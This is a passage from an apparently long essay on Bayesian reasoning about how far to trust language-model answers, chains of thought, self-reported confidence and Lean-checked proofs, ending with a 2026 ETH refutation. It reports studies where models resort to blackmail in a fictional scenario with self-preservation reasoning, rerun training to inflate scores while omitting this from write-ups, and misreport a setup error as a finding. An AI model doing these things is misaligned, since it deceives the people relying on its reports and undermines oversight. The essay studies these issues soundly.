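Suppose some problems need more successive steps than a model can do without writing, and the model gets them right far more often than it would by guessing. It can't have worked out those answers before it began to write, so its written reasoning isn't pure rationalization. The argument depends on the model's accuracy, because a model can guess the answer to even the hardest problem at the start and then defend the guess. The limit on unwritten steps is also high, at eleven thousand operations in a row, which may be enough to settle many questions that people find difficult.

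The written reasoning also may not mean what it seems to mean. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) cites a finding that, on some tasks, reasoning chains improve a model's performance even when their content is invalid. The tokens can evidently help with a computation that a reader wouldn't recover from them.

The argument also depends on how developers build their models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that, on its own version of the measure, hidden depth has grown slowly in openly available models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But some proposed designs carry the model's internal state from one token to the next without turning it into words. Hidden computation could then continue throughout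 the text, and a problem's difficulty would no longer be a reason to think that the written reasoning produced the conclusion.

### Deleting a step to see what it was worth

Howson's earlier answer to the problem of old evidence was to remove E from what a scientist knows and ask how much learning E would then change her credence in T. A scientist can only imagine this, but a researcher can do something like it to a model by deleting a sentence from the prompt or the chain of thought, running the same model again and comparing its answers. This comparison has the same form as Howson's, which is between a credence with the fact and a credence without it.

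Chihara's objection, that the rest of what someone knows may still entail the deleted fact, applies here too. Suppose a prompt lists a club's payments of $40, $60 and $100, gives their total as $200, and asks whether the club has exceeded its budget of $150. If a researcher deletes the total, the model can add up the payments, and if she deletes the payments instead, it can read the total. The answer is yes either way, so each deletion on its own makes the deleted information look irrelevant. If she deletes both, the answer may change, but she can't tell how much of the change is due to the total.

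Macar and colleagues found that when an idea is deleted from a chain of thought, the model often writes it again a few sentences later. They studied a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail. Whenever a deleted idea came back, they had the model rewrite the text from that point, and they counted the attempts it took before the idea stayed away. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the model's decisions. Sentences that laid out a plan took more attempts to remove and affected the decisions more. With only a single deletion, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

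This method has the same drawback as setting aside the astronomer's records along with E. A chain in which the plan never reappears may differ from the original in many other ways, and those differences may cause some of the effect.

Deleting a reasoning step from the text doesn't change the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the step's information from the weights. They had four small models write chains of thought for multiple-choice questions. For each step, they retrained a copy of the model to make that step's content less likely, then asked the copy to answer without writing a chain. For between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, there was at least one step whose removal changed the answer. The copies still gave the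 same answers as before to about 95% or more of a set of other questions, so the retraining had done little general damage.

If the answer doesn't change, Tutek and colleagues say the retraining may have failed to remove the information, the model may have had another good way to reach the answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. But the altered copies answered without writing anything, so a changed answer shows that the model relied on the information in the step, not that writing the step down helped.

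Pregel (2023) similarly argues, against Sprenger's theorem, that a calculation with E artificially removed can't explain a rise in confidence that happened while E was known. A deletion test likewise shows what a model's answer depends on, but not when the model came to depend on it. A researcher has to measure the model's confidence before and after it writes the step, with everything else still in place, to find out whether its confidence rose as it wrote. Boppana and colleagues' probe comes closer to doing this.

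### Good arguments in unfaithful chains

A chain of thought can contain a sound argument even if the model settled on its answer beforehand. Suppose a model guesses that a large number isn't prime, and then looks for a factor to justify the guess. If it finds one, the number isn't prime, whatever led to the guess.

This is consistent with the rule about arguments that a model would have written either way. If a model always tries to defend its answer, the attempt has a likelihood ratio of 1. But a model can't produce a nontrivial factor of a prime number, so a successful attempt is conclusive for a reader who can recognise success. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of a model's arguments for true claims and 5% of its arguments for false ones. An argument she accepts has a likelihood ratio of 18. If a layperson accepts 90% and 80% of the same arguments, the ratio for him is about 1.1.

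Arcuschin and colleagues found chains that would deceive a hasty reader in this way. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and looked for illogical steps in solutions that reached the right answer. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers n some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after careful examination there were no solutions for any n above 1. Its answer, n = 1, is right, but the chain contains no such examination. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are often more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

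A chain may also provide evidence unrelated to its argument. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured how uncertain five small models were at each token. Uncertainty fell more steeply in chains that ended in a correct answer. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, a simple classifier based on such patterns could pick out the correct one up to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of logic puzzles, though, it did little better than guessing for two of the models. A pattern like this can have a likelihood ratio above 1 even if the written argument is worthless.

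A faithful chain can still be worthless, as when a model picks an answer at random and writes that it did.

Arguments that fall short of proof need more care, because a model can mislead by leaving out facts, without writing anything false. Suppose ten facts bear on whether a company should recall a product, five on each side. A model that has already settled on a recall may list only the five in favour. A manager who didn't know those five facts learns something from each of them. But if the model would have left out any facts against a recall, their absence from the list is no evidence that none exist.

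## How far a reader should move on a model's conclusion

A manager who can't tell how a model reached its answer can still treat the answer as a reading from an instrument. Suppose her credence that a product is faulty is 0.3. On claims of this kind, the model affirms 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, and it affirms this one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so

new odds = 3/7 × 4.5 = 13.5/7,

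which is a credence of about 0.66. If the model had denied the claim, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.8, and her credence would have fallen to about 0.05.

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 300 are true and 700 are false. The model labels 270 of the true claims and 140 of the false ones as true, so the probability that a claim with that label is true is 270/410, or about 0.66. Many people would expect a higher figure from a model that recognises 90% of true claims.

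The manager will seldom know the two rates this precisely. She may try to make up for that by asking the model again, asking a different model, or asking the model how sure it is.

### Asking the same model again

A second yes from the same model may add little evidence, because the same weights produce both answers and whatever caused an error the first time may well cause it again. Suppose that a second yes follows a first with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. The second yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.7, about 1.36, and raises her credence from 0.66 to 0.72. If the model's errors were independent from one attempt to the next, the second yes would have multiplied her odds by another 4.5 and raised her credence to 0.90. A no on the second attempt would have moved her much further, from 0.66 down to 0.24, because its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.3.

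*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models made rough numerical estimates. It splits the error in each answer into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a random part. The random parts were almost uncorrelated from one sample to the next, so averaging many samples removes them but leaves the common part. Someone who asks a hundred times therefore gets a very precise measurement of what the model tends to answer, which may still be wrong.

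Self-consistency is a popular technique in which a model is asked the same question repeatedly and its most common answer is taken. The rationale is that an unsure model will scatter its answers, so agreement suggests the answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with models from the Qwen3 family, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times. Where a model gave at least two wrong answers to a problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, would match.

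Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The probability rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the rise might reflect a change in which problems it gets wrong. But the probability also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. This is a reason to think that the 0.7 in the manager's example should be higher for a model that reasons.

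When a reader needs a second opinion on a model's answer, she gets less out of it if the model reasons. That is no reason to switch the reasoning off, because she also needs a second opinion less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% when the models reasoned.

Strong agreement among a model's samples can be weak evidence that its answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right on 48% of the questions overall. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was right on 52% of those. Strong agreement therefore moved the odds of a right answer from 48:52 to 52:48, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to reason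 step by step, the majority answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time under strong agreement, a ratio of about 1.9.

These numbers come from students' coursework, where prompts varied and nobody recorded the model versions. Ding repeated part of the comparison under controlled conditions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers were more consistent than the smaller model's but no more accurate. Both models are old and neither is a reasoning model, so I would not apply the ratios to a current model, but anyone with an answer key can repeat the calculation on one.

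A model can also repeat a factual mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model made nine errors on a sample of trivia questions, and in four of those cases all three further attempts supported the wrong answer. The same happened with two of a Claude Sonnet model's eight errors. These samples are tiny, but they fit the idea that resampling can reproduce the same error.

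Repeating the question in the same conversation is even worse, because the earlier answers become part of the model's input and its probabilities can drift, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Then even the random part of each answer isn't independent of the others.

### Asking a different model

A second model from a different company may be a better check, but models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do this more than inaccurate ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

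In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote's lower score is weaker evidence of shared errors than it looks, because a vote that includes weak models can do worse than the best model even if their errors have little in common. The 87% is more direct evidence, though people would also tend to choose the same wrong option if it were very tempting.

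The study of rough estimates also had 15 models. The average errors of any two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging all 15 would have reduced the error nearly fourfold, but on two of the four sets of questions it didn't reduce the error at all.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. If n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r between each pair of errors, the variance of their average error is

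(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

times the variance for one of them. With n = 3 and r = 0.77 this is about 0.85, so the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts its figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

I think this overstates the models' shared bias. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and doesn't happen, three perfect forecasters will all miss by 0.7 in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 must come from this kind of unavoidable luck. Also, the human figure comes from earlier research, so the people weren't answering the same questions.

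The manager should still consult a second model if doing so takes little time or money, mainly because the two might disagree. As with repeated samples, she would learn more from a disagreement than from an agreement.

### One success out of ten

Sometimes a reader gets a model's answer second-hand. Suppose a colleague tells the manager that the model supported the claim, and she learns that he asked it ten times and is reporting only that one attempt came out in favour. He says nothing about the other nine. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one would affirm a true claim is practically 1. The probability that at least one would affirm a false claim is

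1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, and her credence goes from 0.3 to 0.32. The colleague's report is true and almost worthless.

The wording matters, because if she learned that exactly one of the ten attempts supported the claim and the other nine rejected it, she should become nearly certain that the claim is false. A model that affirms 90% of true claims would hardly ever reject a true claim in nine of ten attempts. By not mentioning the nine rejections, he conceals strong evidence against the claim.

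More often, she won't know how many times he tried. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he asked once or ten times, and that he would have passed on any yes. She would then receive a yes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and about 0.55 if it is false, so her credence should rise to about 0.43. Shared errors make this selection less harmful. If all ten attempts would always give the same answer, hiding nine of them would make no difference, and her credence should again be 0.66.

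Models can select their results in the same way without a colleague's help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a technique for training language models that would beat an existing one. When they struggled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

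Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating. The answer hardly matters to the reader, since the effect on the likelihood ratio is the same. She needs the number of attempts and all of their results, which in this case were in the transcripts but not in the write-ups. If she is in charge of the work, she can fix the number of runs beforehand.

### The confidence a model states

The manager could skip most of this if the model's stated probabilities were well calibrated on questions like hers. She could then adopt its probability for the conclusion unless she had relevant information that the model lacked.

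Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four early reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a version of Gemini 2.0. The models usually stated a confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on two older, easier benchmarks and poorly calibrated on harder ones. One explanation is that a model that gives every answer 90% confidence is well calibrated on any test where it gets 90% right. For the Gemini model, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the five benchmarks was −1, so it was well calibrated on the easy tests almost entirely because they were easy. Claude did better, with a correlation of −0.69.

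Studies have found mixed results on whether longer reasoning helps. When Mei and colleagues let Claude and o3-mini reason longer about the GPQA questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points and calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, and calibration error rose more than accuracy did.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. The model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On a second set, about causes of cancer, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect for small models on trick questions, but warns against treating it as a general law.

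*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the reverse on tasks with many correct solutions, where a model has to find as many as it can. On the more complex tasks, models with short reasoning chains stayed confident even as they found a smaller share of the solutions, while models with long chains appropriately became less confident.

A reasonable hypothesis, mostly consistent with these results, is that reasoning improves calibration where it also improves accuracy. More thinking can help a model solve a physics problem or find solutions it had missed. It can't supply an obscure fact that isn't in the weights, or the opinion of a panel of experts, but it can still produce several paragraphs in favour of a guess. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

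On questions that the models got wrong however long they reasoned, more reasoning raised o3-mini's calibration error by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2. This is less alarming than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident when judged only on its wrong answers. One in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong. If sound reasoning had raised a model's confidence in most of its answers, it would also have raised its confidence in some of the wrong ones.

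Stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that rewording the request, without changing the answer under assessment, moved the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A company that acts automatically on any answer above 0.8 would have treated those answers differently depending on the wording.

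Other signs of confidence can be just as hard to interpret. Grünefeld and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, uncertainty patterns in the first 300 tokens predicted correct answers almost as well as those in the whole chain. Althoubi found that, with the same model weights, a high probability on the answer's tokens predicted correct answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on. Out of 280 attempts to improve on a plain majority vote by counting confident answers more heavily, none clearly succeeded.

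A reader should calibrate a model's stated confidence against its track record. If a manager's records show that the model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, she can treat 95% as 70%.

### Models as judges of their own work

A reader can also have a model check the answer. Mei and colleagues gave the chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how confident it was in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA and especially when they instructed the model to look for flaws. A neutral request for a second assessment made calibration slightly worse on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after rereading the chain of thought, and nearly twice as many of its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 95%.

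A judge's approval is evidence that work is good only if the judge is less likely to approve of bad work than of good work. A copy of the model that did the work has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it will tend to approve of mistakes it would have made itself. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce their bias towards their own output, and could make it worse.

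*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of recent models on the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one test, GPT-6 Astra designed and ran a pilot experiment to measure other models. Astra set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Every later step of the analysis may have been correct, but the setup was wrong, and the model that made the mistake also interpreted the results.

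A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference will approve of its work whether or not the work is good, so the likelihood ratio of its approval is close to 1.

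The manager should give little weight to a model's remark that it has checked its answer and found it correct, because the 20% rate of false affirmations already includes whatever checking the model normally does before it replies. But if the model reports a specific flaw, she has something to look into.

### Reliability figures from other problems

The rates of 90% and 20% apply to a class of questions that may not include the manager's. Suppose a benchmark consists of 90% easy questions, of which a model gets 99% right, and 10% hard ones, of which it gets 60% right. Its overall score is 95%. If a user answers the easy questions herself and gives the model only the hard ones, it will be right 60% of the time. Such selection must be very common, because people tend to ask for help with questions they couldn't settle on their own.

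If the model still affirms 90% of true claims on hard questions but affirms half of the false ones instead of a fifth, one yes raises the manager's credence from 0.3 to 0.44 rather than 0.66. If she thinks the two rates for false claims are equally likely, she can use their average, 0.35, which gives a credence of 0.52.

Benchmarks can differ from real work in kind as well as difficulty. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In the later study, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored almost equally on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

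She also can't put the 65% into her formula as it stands, because it is the share of checklist requirements the work met, not the share of tasks completed correctly. The leading models also scored 65% in the earlier round, and Hong and colleagues say that every one of those tasks would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A narrower class of questions is more relevant but has fewer cases. If the manager remembers ten similar questions and the model got nine right, she can't conclude much, since a model that is right only 70% of the time would get at least nine right in about 15% of such samples. Gaifman's reasoner faces the same choice of comparison when judging whether a number is prime. She should probably start from the broader figure and adjust it slightly based on her own ten cases.

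A rate measured on easier problems tends to overstate how reliable a model is. An older rate usually understates it, because this year's models may well be more reliable than last year's.

### Do errors multiply along a long chain?

Some people think that no track record could justify trusting a very long chain of thought. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a well-known argument of this kind about text that a model produces one token at a time. If each step is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

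probability that all n steps are correct = pⁿ.

If each step is independently correct with probability 0.999, the probability that 1,000 steps are all correct is about 0.37. If the probability per step is 0.99, it is about 0.00004. On this argument, a model that reasons for long enough is almost certain to make an error, however reliable each step is.

The formula correctly gives the probability that a chain has no errors, but the reader wants the probability that the answer is correct. The two are equal only if every error goes uncorrected and makes the answer wrong.

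Suppose instead that a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step, and that once off track it notices and repairs the mistake with probability 0.1 at each step. Over a long chain, the share of the time it is on track settles where departures balance returns:

share on track = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91.

After 1,000 steps, a model that can correct itself has almost certainly made mistakes, but the chance that it is on track is 91%, compared with 0.004% without correction. The chance is about the same after 10,000 steps. Reasoning models do correct themselves to some extent, as Zhou and colleagues' small model usually did after a planted false correction.

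A model may also reach its answer by more than one route. Suppose each route is right 82% of the time. If the model tries three routes and gives the answer that at least two of them produce, it will be right about 91% of the time, even though it has taken three times as many steps. This calculation assumes that the routes fail independently. If all three use the same misremembered formula, their agreement adds little evidence.

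The error rate can also vary between problems. Suppose half of a model's chains have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average rate is 1%, so the formula gives 0.37 for 100 steps, but the true share of flawless chains is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.57.

Even where errors do multiply, the result is extremely sensitive to p, and p changes as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need. The length at which a model succeeds half of the time was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. If a model fails at a constant rate and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a 27-hour task about once in 134 million attempts. On the same assumption, a model that completes half of its 27-hour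 tasks fails at a rate of about 2.5% per hour instead of 50%. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but multiplying the old rate would have badly underestimated what later models could do.

The argument is strongest when each step depends on the one before it and nothing later would expose a mistake. A misread diagram, or a wrong fact that the model recalls and never checks, can make everything after it wrong, however good the rest of the reasoning is. GPT-6 Astra's token limit was an error of this kind.

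A reader who knows how often the model's answers are right on problems that take about this much reasoning has little need for the formula. That figure already reflects the errors the model made and failed to repair, so lowering it because the chain of reasoning is long would count them twice. She needs the formula, or something better, only when a chain is far longer than any in the model's track record.

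### Following the argument or taking the model's word

Suppose the manager knows the model's track record, which put her credence at 0.66 after one yes, and also has its chain of thought. Reading it could help her if she can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose also that, for claims the model has affirmed, the expert and the layperson from the earlier example accept its arguments at the same rates as before. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 18 for the expert and about 1.1 for the layperson. If the expert starts from 0.66, her credence rises to about 0.97 if she accepts the argument and falls to 0.17 if she rejects it. The layperson's credence rises from 0.66 to only 0.68 if he accepts it, so reading the argument adds almost nothing to what he learns from the track record.

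Even the expert makes mistakes, so the model's record still affects how confident she should be after she has read the argument. A reader could ignore the record only if she were certain of every step. If the likelihood ratio of the model's yes had been 1.1 instead of 4.5, accepting the same argument would have left the expert with a probability of about 0.89.

An expert who follows an argument also rules out possibilities for herself, as Hacking's bettor did, which she can't do from the record alone. This may raise her credence only slightly more than trusting the model would. The physicist reached 0.73 by working out an entailment and 0.68 by trusting a fallible model's report of it. But if the expert later doubts one of the assumptions, she can see which conclusions depend on it without having to ask the model again.

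In most chains of reasoning, even an expert can check some parts and must rely on the model for others. Suppose the model concludes that a product will crack because its alloy cracks below −20°C and customers use it in northern Norway. The manager can check the inference, and she knows where her customers are, but for the alloy's behaviour she depends on what the model recalled from its training. If her credence in recalled facts of that sort is 0.85 and she is sure of the rest, her credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.85, but checking the logic more carefully won't raise it.

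In such a case, the reader seems to be relying on testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because somebody tells you. Tyler Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) considers whether computers can be sources of testimony. Burge holds that a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. She doesn't first need evidence that the source is reliable. Burge applies this to computers that produce mathematical results, and argues that someone who relies on one can gain a priori knowledge, even though she uses her eyes to read the output.

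Burge compared accepting a message from another mind, or from a suitable machine, to relying on memory. A mathematician at the end of a long proof relies on remembering that she established the earlier lines, but we don't normally say that her theorem rests on empirical evidence about how good her memory is. Her memory preserves the earlier results for later use, and Burge thought that a message can pass results from one reasoner to another in much the same way.

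This is an alternative to treating the model as a gauge, because a gauge deserves no trust until somebody has tested it. It also describes how people use computers for arithmetic. But I doubt it helps much with language models. Burge's entitlement no longer holds when there are reasons for doubt, and the record of confident errors provides many. Understandable prose is also a poor sign of a reliable source when a model can write it for either side of a question, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did about the river and the salt flat.

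Burge's principle also gives no number for how far a reader should move. It may explain why a reader who knows nothing about a source is allowed to believe it at all, but the manager has to decide whether to recall a product, so she needs to know how often the model affirms false claims. It doesn't matter to her whether her knowledge counts as a priori, just as it didn't matter to Hacking's engineer with her soap film.

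A layperson who can't follow an argument can look beyond the model's own record by asking an expert to read the argument. If he knows the expert's record, her acceptance raises his confidence in the conclusion from 0.66 to 0.97, just as it raised hers, although he has learned nothing about why the conclusion is true.

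## Conclusions that can be checked without trusting the reasoning

A layperson who relies on an expert to check a model's reasoning is trusting the expert instead of the model, but he can check some conclusions without trusting either. If a model gives two factors of a large number, he can multiply them on a calculator to confirm that the number isn't prime. Theorems can rarely be checked so easily by hand, but a small program can now check a formal proof, even one millions of lines long.

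### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician, or a model, can write both a theorem and its proof. A Lean proof has to supply every step, including those that a proof on paper would leave for a trained reader to fill in. A part of Lean called the kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks each step of the finished proof against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

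Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, describes how strict the proof assistant Lean is in *Complexity and Lean* (2026). A well-known argument about randomised algorithms needs a certain quantity to be less than 1, which fails for very short inputs. People ignore this on paper, but Lean requires a separate argument for those inputs. It also requires a proof that a simple combination of bit operations runs in a reasonable time, a fact so obvious that Fortnow left it out when he published the argument himself.

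Anyone who believes a theorem because a proof assistant's kernel accepted its proof is still trusting the kernel, which could have a bug. But the kernel is short enough for people to read, and programmers have written independent versions that recheck the same proofs.

A reader who accepts a Lean proof is also trusting its axioms. Lean proofs normally use three, including a form of the axiom of choice, but an author can add more, and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. An author can also skip a step by writing "sorry", which marks the step as assumed rather than proved, as mvidmar explains in the newsletter *The AI Architect*. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a reader can find added axioms and skipped steps in seconds.

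The statement needs more care, because the kernel checks the theorem in the file, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that a method quickly solves every problem of some kind, but the file's definition of "problem" accidentally leaves out any with more than ten variables. The theorem could then be worthless even though it is true and correctly proved.

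### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 two AI companies overturned a belief that many computer scientists had held since 1999 about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions. Each condition names three on-off switches and a position for each, and it is met if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The question is whether some setting of all the switches meets every condition.

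With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰. The best method known in August 2026 took far fewer steps than trying them all. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, it took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n switches, or roughly 400 billion for 100. Each extra switch still multiplied the work by about 1.307.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers had found several different ways to attack such problems, and all ran into similar limits. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, describe how these limits had led to a conjecture even stronger than ETH.

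OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations on 26 October. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's running time is a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time, which is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

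According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October by writing 14 million tokens, with no human input. Whether such an algorithm exists doesn't depend on any fact about the physical world, so this is learning by calculation on a very large scale.

Even with a chain of that length, a reader of the checked proof doesn't need to estimate how often the model makes mistakes or corrects itself. The kernel would have rejected a bad step however the model reached the proof, even if the model was rationalizing an early guess.

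Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). An unchecked refutation by a model might be five times as likely to appear if ETH is false as if it is true. That would raise their odds against ETH from 1/9 to 5/9, leaving their credence in ETH at about 0.64. If ETH is true, a refutation can pass Lean's kernel only through a fault in the kernel, the axioms or the formal statement. If this makes the likelihood ratio 1,000 for a refutation that passes, their odds against ETH become 1,000/9 and their credence in it drops below 0.01.

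Experts have updated in about this way. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast." An OpenAI model has also solved a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the solution is correct because it has a Lean formalization, though he expects to need some time to digest it.

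Expert reading is a weaker test of correctness. A serious error in the analysis of László Babai's famous algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months until Harald Helfgott found it, and Babai then repaired the analysis.

### Matching the file to the claim

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) objects that Anthropic's models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of them reviewed it, and models also compared it with the printed paper. Copies of a model share its blind spots, so their approval is weak evidence. This matters only for whether the formal theorem is the intended one, because Lean's kernel checks the steps of the proof regardless of who wrote them.

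A person can check that without reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are short. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did so for OpenAI's version within a day, and found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the intended result, with the slower running time. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements himself but did not compare them with the papers.

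One real gap was that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that by 6 November Carlos Toledo, an independent programmer working with Claude, had published checks connecting the two. Toledo adds that the match between Lean's definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem." This will be true of any formal proof, because the textbook definition is in English and somebody has to understand both versions and judge that they mean the same.

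Simpler proofs help with this weakness. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own within two days of the announcement, giving up the best possible running time to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) drew attention to a simpler refutation. By then the argument had also reached amateurs. *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) is an outline of it by a blogger with a doctorate in physics.

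Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that the formal statement contains a mistake, and a 5% chance that experts have missed an error in a short written proof. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. They aren't completely independent, since the short proofs started from the models' ideas. But a badly chosen definition in a Lean file wouldn't make a false step in O'Donnell's paper look true.

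### What else should change

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a stronger version of ETH that concerns puzzles with more switches in each condition. SETH implies ETH, so a reader who becomes certain that ETH is false must also become certain that SETH is false.

Results that assumed either hypothesis need more thought. Anthropic counts over 800 papers with such results. One of the best known concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one text into another. The usual method takes about n² steps for texts of length n, and researchers proved that no method is substantially faster if SETH is true. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH. But he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon, so he took them as a sign that such problems were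 extremely hard.

The theorem about edit distance is still correct. It says what would follow from SETH, and that hasn't changed. But take someone who had a credence of 0.8 in SETH, and who thought it 50% likely that edit distance would be just as hard if SETH were false. Her credence that no substantially faster method exists was

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

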